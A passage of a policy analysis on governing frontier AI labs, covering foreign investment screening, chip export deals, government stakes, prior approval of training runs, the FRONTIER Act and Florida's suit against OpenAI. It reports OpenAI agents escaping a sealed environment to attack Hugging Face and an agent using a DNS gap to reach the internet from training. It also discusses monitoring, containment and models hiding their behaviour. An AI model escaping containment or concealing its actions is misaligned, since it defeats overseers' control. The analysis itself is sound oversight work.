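ECAR, or effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's effective training compute (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach into other systems (R). A and R are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models, respectively. The hypothetical model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would score 6 × 10²⁴ if A were 0.5 and R were 0.1. If the lab then let it run code and connected it to more systems, raising A to 0.9 and R to 0.4, the score would rise to about 4.3 × 10²⁵. ECAR can therefore register a sevenfold increase in risk after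 training has ended, which a compute threshold would not capture.

The coordinator could respond by requiring more testing, independent audits or tighter limits on what the model can access. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly, much as banks may have to build up capital during a lending boom. Mehta suggests a voluntary pilot first, since no American agency has the authority to impose the system.

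The comparison with banking is weakest where the scores depend on judgement. Supervisors have decades of data on loan defaults, but nobody has comparable data on misaligned models. A model in a sealed test environment would also get a very low score for reach. Mehta adds a minimum for highly capable models, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment, so the minimum would have to be fairly high.

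## Sovereign funds and the screening of foreign money

When a foreign government uses its own money to buy shares in a lab, no bank supervisor oversees the purchase. Several governments have done this through sovereign funds or state-backed companies. The United States, Britain and many EU countries review some of these purchases for national security risks and can block them before the lab receives the money.

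### State investors in American labs

By late November 2026, investors backed by four governments had bought stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Most of these investors have not announced what they paid.

| Investor | Lab | When it invested | Known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Several rounds, then the November 2026 share sale | Paper gain of about $20 billion |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 and earlier | Not announced |
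| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | Not announced |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Not announced |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | Not announced |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Announced February 2026 | $3 billion invested |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Three rounds, September 2025 to May 2026 | More than $4.5 billion invested, worth about $15 billion at the offer price |
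| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Rounds up to May 2026 | Not announced |

MGX has the widest spread of investments. The state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports MGX's paper gain on Anthropic and its purchase of more shares when Anthropic listed. MGX has also closed a fund with investors from Asia, Europe and North America as well as the Middle East, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

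MGX owns shares in three rival labs. If Anthropic delayed a model and its customers moved to OpenAI, MGX would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI shares, so it has less reason than most shareholders to oppose caution at a single lab. But it would lose on all three investments if the labs slowed down together.

Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* describes GIC, a Singaporean state investor, as one of Anthropic's largest investors, but the fund owns only about 1% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). GIC also helps Anthropic obtain infrastructure, and in August 2026 the two formed a partnership with the Australian firm Macquarie to build data centres. Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, plans to raise AI from about 6% of its portfolio to as much as 15% by 2031, according to 金融界's *淡马锡披露持有Anthropic及OpenAI，组合目标加码AI相关资产至最多15%*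 (2026). On its present $400 billion portfolio, that would be a rise from about $24 billion to as much as $60 billion.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined three Anthropic funding rounds in nine months (Darasha, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund works through HUMAIN, an AI company it launched in 2025. The fund now owns 51% of HUMAIN, and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). HUMAIN's xAI shares became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged (Semafor, *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

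State funds still supply little of the labs' money. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists MGX and Temasek among the investors in OpenAI's March 2026 round. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the total, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. All other investors together supplied about $12 billion.

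### Anthropic's change of mind

In March 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* notes that the founders had the right to reject a buyer. A company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, so in practice the refusal covered Saudi Arabia but not the whole Gulf.

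In a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would "enrich dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

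Amodei wanted purely financial investors but opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use them for military power. He also saw that investors could gain soft power without formal rights, since a lab that hopes for their money in the next round has a reason to please them.

Biddle (2026) asks in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* how a company that wants to keep AI away from repressive governments can be partly owned by Abu Dhabi. The financial argument for accepting the money also looks weaker in hindsight, because two months after the memo, investors offered Anthropic far more than it had asked for. It could probably have done without Qatar's share. This demand to invest also limits the soft power Amodei worried about, for as long as it lasts.

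### How the United States screens a small stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its power over a deal depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the investor gain control? Control means the power to decide important matters, which can come with much less than half the shares. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A holding of up to 10% doesn't count if it is purely passive.
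2. If there is no control, is the business sensitive? It is if it deals in critical technologies (mostly items under export control), critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.
3. If the business is sensitive, does the investor get a special right? A board or observer seat, access to private technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology or data makes the deal a "covered investment", which CFIUS can review. An ordinary shareholder's vote does not.
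4. Do the parties have to file? They do if the investor takes at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. They also have to file, in most cases, if the company would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor. They must then notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing, or risk a fine as large as the deal itself.

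Filing is otherwise voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative, even years later. A full review usually takes up to 90 days. The president can then block the deal or order the investor to sell.

Suppose a sovereign fund holds a 1% stake worth $15 billion in a lab, with no special rights. The fund has neither control nor a covered investment, so CFIUS can't review the purchase. If another fund paid $1 million for a tiny stake and an observer seat at the same lab, CFIUS could review that purchase if the lab counted as a sensitive business. HUMAIN's owners easily meet the 49% test, but HUMAIN's $3 billion investment bought little more than 1% of xAI, which SpaceX valued at $250 billion in the merger.

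The exemption for passive stakes makes sense if the aim is to prevent espionage, because a shareholder who sees no technical information has little to steal. It is less suited to preventing investors from influencing a company with the promise of future money.

A new lab may also fall outside the category of sensitive businesses until it has users or works with controlled technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export-control list. That would probably have made their developers sensitive businesses, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The government could use export rules of this kind to extend CFIUS's powers over labs without asking Congress to amend the investment law.

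Where CFIUS has power, it can affect a company at an early stage. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that CFIUS had made a fund linked to Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a young chip company that Sam Altman had backed. Another chip company, Cerebras, had to postpone its initial public offering in 2024 while CFIUS examined an investment by G42. G42 agreed to take non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025. The same procedure would apply to a frontier lab, though neither of these companies was one.

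### Screening in Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. It requires buyers to notify the government before they pass 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas. These include artificial intelligence, though the definition covers only certain uses, such as cybersecurity and identifying people. A deal that needed approval but did not get it is void. Ministers can also call in a smaller purchase for review up to five years later if it gives the buyer material influence over the company.

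Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. It has no minimum turnover, so it covers even a new lab with no sales. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, by contrast, fell outside the British competition authority's jurisdiction partly because Anthropic sold too little in Britain. The Act also covers intellectual property. In July 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

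In the EU, each country decides for itself whether to block an investment. France, the home of Mistral, requires approval when an investor from outside the EU passes 25% of the votes in a sensitive company, or 10% if the company is listed. Its list of sensitive activities includes AI research. The revised EU screening regulation, which negotiators agreed on in December 2025, will require every member state to screen investments in a common set of sectors that includes AI and semiconductors. It will also cover EU buyers controlled by investors from outside the EU. The European Commission can give an opinion but cannot block an investment. Countries have 18 months to prepare once the regulation is in force, so it will not apply before mid-2027.

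A passive 1% stake would normally escape the British and EU rules too, because both look for influence over the company.

### American money in Chinese labs

The United States also restricts investment in the other direction. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 limits what Americans may invest in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. For AI, it depends partly on training compute:

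- Americans may not invest in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data consist mainly of biological sequences.
- They must report an investment within 30 days if the model took more than 10²³ operations.
- They may not invest, whatever the compute, if the system is meant only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

The rule's main threshold is the same as the EU AI Act's. Investors have to make reasonable inquiries before they invest, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the deal. An American fund that put $500 million into a Chinese lab above the threshold could be fined up to $1 billion. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares.

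President Biden had based the rule on emergency powers, so a successor could have revoked it without Congress. In December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence law. The Act extends the restrictions beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other countries. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue new regulations, which could change the thresholds. The existing rule remains in force in the meantime.

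The rule meets all four conditions for leverage over American investors, but it affects Chinese labs less because they can find money elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, got its money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. The rule also treats careful and reckless labs the same.

### Whether these laws could support safety conditions

CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a national-security risk that arises from the transaction. Measures against theft easily meet that test. If a foreign fund wanted a board seat, CFIUS could require the lab to keep its weights on isolated computers, appoint a government-approved security officer, and admit an outside auditor. CFIUS enforces such agreements, and in 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking one.

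A duty to test every model for deception would be harder to justify, because the risk does not arise from the foreign investment. The model would be just as deceptive if all the money came from Americans. British ministers would face the same difficulty, because their conditions must also address a risk from the acquisition and be proportionate to it.

American governments have nevertheless interpreted national security very broadly. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the companies had to give the US government a "golden share", a single share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. Courts cannot review a president's finding that a deal threatens national security, although they can insist on a fair procedure. An administration that used the law to protect steel jobs could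 probably also use it to demand safety tests at an AI lab.

The lab could still avoid the tests by turning the foreign investor away. Conditions that apply only to foreign money have little effect on a company that can raise as much as it needs at home.

The outbound rule is a better model for safety legislation because it already requires investors to find out how much compute a company has used before they invest. A law that made investment in American labs depend on a security audit could use the same check. Congress would have to pass such a law, since the current one covers only countries of concern. But investors and their lawyers would know how to comply.

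### Chips in exchange for investment

The United States has had more influence over Gulf governments by controlling chip exports than by reviewing their investments. Companies need an American licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, so the US government can set terms before a data centre opens.

In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would build it, and OpenAI would use part of it. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to keep the chips from being diverted to China.

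The Commerce Department approved the first Nvidia shipments only in October 2025, after the UAE had made firmer plans for its American investments. In November it allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting rules. HUMAIN made new agreements with Nvidia and xAI the same month, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. It invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. HUMAIN and xAI also plan to build more than 500 megawatts of data centres and use xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*.

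The United States has the stronger position for now, because Gulf data centres need new chips every few years and Washington can refuse to license their export. That leverage will weaken if labs come to depend on Gulf electricity and buildings, because a refusal would then hurt American companies too. Chips are also much harder to control once they have arrived.

In the month of the Abu Dhabi announcement, it emerged that MGX would use a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, to buy a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The New York Times found no proof that this was payment for the chips, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Still, a president whose family profits from an investor is poorly placed to set conditions on that investor's government.

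The published terms concern investment, diversion and physical security. The United States chose to ask for money and loyalty, although it had the legal authority and an eager buyer, and could have required any lab training on these chips to test its models first.

### Governments as shareholders

Britain's Sovereign AI fund buys small stakes in young companies, typically for £1 million to £10 million. In November 2026 it joined a funding round for Fractile, a chip company worth more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Even £10 million would buy at most 0.2% of the company. The fund expects companies to have a meaningful presence in Britain, such as their headquarters, founders or much of their staff. The government's stated aims are jobs, growth and less dependence on foreign technology, and it announced no safety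 conditions.

The state-owned British Business Bank has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in London. That gives the government a financial interest in the lab. It might also have had some say over the lab's security at the start, but it would have had to ask for it before other investors filled the funding round.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests in thousands of companies and publishes expectations for all of them. In 2023 its managers said that boards should take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it and manage the risks. The fund voted for the 2024 proposal that asked Apple to report on its use of AI. But it can buy shares in an unlisted company only if the board already intends to list the company, so it has no influence while a lab is being founded and little before the lab's models are in wide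 use.

The fund can also exclude companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their business with Israel. The government would not risk that because the shares were too important to the fund's returns. A similar rule about dangerous AI would affect many of the same companies.

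In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already promised the company. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. That condition protects domestic production, as the golden share in U.S. Steel does. Public ownership also has supporters on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

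### Owning and regulating the same lab

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies while relying on them for services and, in some cases, for taxes and investment returns. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion lab whose shareholders would lose $50 billion from a six-month delay, a government that owned 10% would lose $5 billion. Because the government would also be responsible for citizens the model might harm, it has, in principle, better reasons than a private investor to accept the delay. In practice, the loss would appear in that year's accounts, while the disaster might never happen.

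Separating the state's roles as investor and regulator helps. A fund can have its own managers and a duty to earn returns, while an independent agency sets the safety rules without regard to the share price. Norway's suspension of company exclusions from its sovereign fund suggests that this separation may fail when the sums are large, because politicians can change the rules for both the fund and the agency.

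A golden share would also reduce the conflict, because it would pay no dividend and so give the government no financial reason to favour growth. The government would have real leverage over training if the share carried a veto over training runs above a set size, the lab had to announce each run in advance, and the lab risked losing its contracts if it went ahead without consent. The lab would have to agree to these terms, or a legislature would have to impose them.

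Whether such a veto led to more caution would depend on the government that held it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute was still unresolved in June. If the department had owned a golden share in Anthropic, it could have used the share to demand fewer safeguards.

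## Requiring approval before training

A prior-approval rule would forbid every lab from taking a given step until a public body permitted it, whereas a golden share would give one government a veto over one lab. None of the AI laws described so far requires prior approval for training, though governments do require it for drug trials and nuclear reactors. In 2026, members of Congress and a state attorney general proposed ways to stop the development of an AI model.

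### From notice to permission

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a country could reach prior approval in three steps:

1. A lab tells the government that it plans a frontier training run.
2. The lab also submits a risk assessment, perhaps as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and independent assessors or auditors examine it.
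3. A regulator decides whether the run may go ahead. If the lab can't show that the risks are low enough, it may not start.

Belfield expects governments to add steps as models become more capable, so a country might stay at the first or second step for years. The European Union is roughly at the first. At the second, the government would learn why the lab thinks the training run is safe, as well as how much compute it will use. No one would have the power to refuse the run until the third step.

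The main sanction would be denying a company access to chips. A government could let companies build up large stocks of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. The threat of losing access would deter a lab far more than the fines in the state laws, because a lab can't train without chips.

Belfield assumes that five to ten companies can afford frontier training runs and that each does one or two a year, so a regulator would have at most 20 applications a year to review. But labs now repeat reinforcement learning many times on the same pre-trained model, and requiring separate approval for each round could multiply that number. A regulator would probably have to approve a whole programme of training at once, or review only the runs likely to make a model much more capable.

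Belfield also argues that a risk assessment would add little work, since labs already plan and check their runs carefully. This is fair for the document itself, but waiting for a decision can also cost money. If 100,000 chips stood idle for 30 days at $2.50 an hour each, the lab would lose $180 million, almost the price of the hypothetical 35-day run. It could avoid most of that loss by using the chips to serve customers or by applying early. A review with no deadline would be much more expensive than one with a firm deadline, which could finish before the chips were available because labs usually book capacity at least a year ahead.

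### What a lab could show in advance

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before a training run begins there is no system to deploy, so the lab would instead have to argue that it can contain the model during training, notice trouble and stop in time, even if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. It would not need to certify that the model will be harmless, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047.

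OpenAI has already gathered some evidence of this kind. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. The table combines these practices with the contents Belfield suggests.

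| What the lab would argue | Evidence it could have before the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It knows roughly what the model will be able to do | Results from smaller runs and from the previous model | Dangerous abilities are hard to forecast |
| The model can't get out | Escape attempts by existing models on the same systems | The new model may be better at escaping |
| Staff will notice bad behaviour and stop the run | Drills, measured response times and a named person with authority to stop | The model may hide what it is doing |
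| Nobody can steal the weights | An outside security test | A foreign intelligence service may be better than the testers |
| The lab will check its forecasts as it goes | A timetable of tests, with results that would end the run | Someone has to set those limits, and the lab will want loose ones |

A regulator could verify evidence such as response times. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

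Evidence of containment is less reliable. In September 2026, about a month after OpenAI described its tighter network restrictions, one of its agents reached a public chatbot from inside a training environment. It used a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An honest and thorough safety case written in August could still have missed that gap.

A regulator could reduce its reliance on forecasts by approving a run in parts. For the hypothetical model, it might permit the first fifth (2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or seven days of training) and decide on the rest after testing the unfinished model. The lab would have spent about $42 million on computing by then. But a model that looks harmless after a week of pre-training may acquire its most dangerous skills in post-training, so the regulator would need to make another decision at that stage.

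### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI itself argued for documents of this kind in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to anticipate than an aircraft's or a reactor's. Sam Altman had already said that OpenAI was writing safety cases before the runs it expected to improve a model substantially, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

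Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so the lab can test that model before it asks to continue. This makes approval much easier than it would be before pre-training. Requiring approval at this stage would also be useful because models often learn to use tools and work through long tasks during reinforcement learning.

Belfield wants a regulator to make the decision, but OpenAI makes it internally. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

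On 30 November the company proposed a standard for the whole industry. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As the main measure it suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in a test text and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave each a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

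Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a trigger because it falls when a lab finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more chips. Labs can also forecast it fairly well from small runs, so a regulator could learn beforehand that a run was likely to cross a threshold. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding without making it better at predicting ordinary prose. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests and accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement.

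It therefore matters who does the judging. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules based on capabilities. If Congress wrote the thresholds into law and gave the decision to an agency, OpenAI's proposal would come close to Belfield's third step.

### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", so the agency can't block a trial by being slow. It can order a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk.

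Before human trials begin, the FDA knows a good deal about a drug because it already exists and the company has tested it on animals. Even so, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The agency can tolerate such poor forecasts because the first trials involve few volunteers, who usually start on low doses, and because it can stop a trial later.

The FDA analogy fits pre-training poorly, because pre-training creates the model, and a company generally needs no permission from the FDA to create a new compound in its laboratory. The analogy works much better for reinforcement learning or internal use, when the model already exists and the regulator could ask for test results before allowing the lab to proceed gradually. The 30-day deadline would also suit AI if the regulator had enough specialists to read an application in that time. With too few, it would usually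 let the deadline pass without responding.

### Construction permits for reactors

Under the older of its two main procedures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owner of a new reactor to get a construction permit before building it and an operating licence before running it. The commission can grant the construction permit while the design is still incomplete. To grant it at that stage, the commission requires the owner to identify the remaining safety questions and have a research programme to answer them, and it must be reasonably confident of getting the answers before the plant is finished.

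The construction permit for a nuclear reactor is the closest precedent for a safety case about a model that doesn't exist yet, because the regulator approves a plan with known gaps. But the regulator knows the site, and engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from physics. No comparable theory predicts a model's abilities from its design. AI development also moves much faster. Kairos Power waited about two years for permission to build its Hermes test reactor, which it received in December 2023. A planned AI model would be out of date after such a wait.

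An early case from nuclear regulation shows how one approval can affect the next decision. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, permitted an experimental reactor near Detroit although its own advisory committee doubted that there was enough evidence of safety. Labour unions sued, arguing that once the owners had spent the money, the commission would find it hard to refuse an operating licence. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961 because the commission remained legally free to refuse. The commission later granted the licence, and in October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

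A lab that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an approved training run would put similar pressure on whoever decided whether the model could be used. A regulator could limit this pressure by stating in the first approval which test results would later lead to a refusal.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily transmitted among mammals through the air. Biologists call this gain-of-function research. The pause stopped about 20 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing individual proposals before funding them.

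Officials knew from grant applications which virus the scientists would use, what they planned to change and why. They did not know what the altered virus would do, because the experiment was meant to find that out. In this respect, frontier training is more like this research than like a drug trial. The danger can arise in the laboratory, long before there is a product, and officials have to decide based on what the researchers can reasonably expect.

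The legal power behind the pause does not extend to privately funded work, because the pause was a condition on public money. The White House could only encourage privately funded scientists to join it. The same gap remained under the later review. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains without federal review, and the university argued that it needed none because it had paid for the experiments itself.

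Private investors pay for almost all frontier training. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but Anthropic alone had raised about 700 times that amount by mid-2026. The government could attach safety conditions to such contracts, but a lab that disliked the conditions could give up the money.

### The Frontier Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would apply directly to private labs. Labs would not need permission to start training, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

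The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and meets the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The model must also contribute to the harm by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on a lab on 1 March. The lab has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days, by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. No court could review the provisional order before the final one, except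 on constitutional grounds, so the lab might lose six weeks before a judge considered its other objections.

A lab that ignored an order could owe $10 million for each violation, with each day counting separately, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. If a lab ignored an order for the last six days of the hypothetical run, a single continuing violation would cost it $60 million, much less than the $210 million it had spent on the run. The threat of prison would probably do more than the fine to make the lab's managers obey.

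The bill's definitions may not cover the early part of a training run. The bill applies to a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical run would pass that threshold only in its last week. Before then, a lab could argue that it had no frontier model to suspend. Legislators could fix this by covering any run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

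The harder problem is that the secretary would need a factual basis for finding that a catastrophe was present or impending, and would seldom have one before training. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have a government-licensed outside verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. A new lab without revenue would have no verifier, but the secretary could still issue an order against it.

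The bill would also close other routes to prior approval. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside verification or incident reporting. The ban on state rules expressly covers any requirement to obtain approval "as a condition of" training or release, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks. If Congress passed this text, states could no longer create the kind of permit Belfield describes, and the bill would not create a federal one.

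The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). It was still in committee in mid-September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped at the time for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a full House vote in December. The Senate would also have to pass the package.

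Other bills focus on release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the plan could recommend licensing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). An earlier bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing, but it lapsed when the previous U.S. Congress ended in January 2025.

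### What a court could order

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to get a form of prior approval without a new law. On 28 September 2026 he asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing "any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In the same motion, he asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from calling it safe.

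The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suit's claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, but the request for an injunction relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Uthmeier argues that under this law he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, meaning that he is likely to win. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

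Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council a week earlier that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. Uthmeier called his motion a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

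OpenAI replied that it had already paused the training of its most capable models and that safety rules should cover the whole industry. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not decided, and no ruling had emerged by early October.

The statute Uthmeier relies on fits some of his requests better than others. A court can easily treat a false claim about safety as a deceptive trade practice. It is harder to see how OpenAI deceives or mistreats a Florida consumer by training a model that nobody outside the company has used. The court would also have to decide who could approve a model and by what standard, because a Florida injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A legislature would normally settle those questions and give an agency the staff to apply the answers.

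A further obstacle is that the statute provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would have force outside Florida. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and trains in data centres elsewhere. A court can sometimes order a company before it to act in another state, but the Constitution limits how far one state may control business that takes place entirely in others. The judge could more safely forbid OpenAI to offer new models in Florida until an outside body had approved them. OpenAI would then lose customers in Florida, but its training would not be affected unless many states did the same.

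A California court would have an easier task because OpenAI's managers work in the state. California filed its own lawsuit in November, seeking orders on how OpenAI tests its models, and a judge could enforce those orders against the people who run the tests.

Unlike attorneys general, advocacy groups that sue labs must show an injury of their own. In federal court, the Supreme Court has required future injuries to be "certainly impending" or at least a substantial risk. A fear that some later model will be catastrophic probably isn't enough if everyone shares it equally. Under California's unfair-competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Groups therefore have a better chance with complaints about finished products, such as misleading claims to paying customers, than with a request to halt training.

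### Whether training is protected speech

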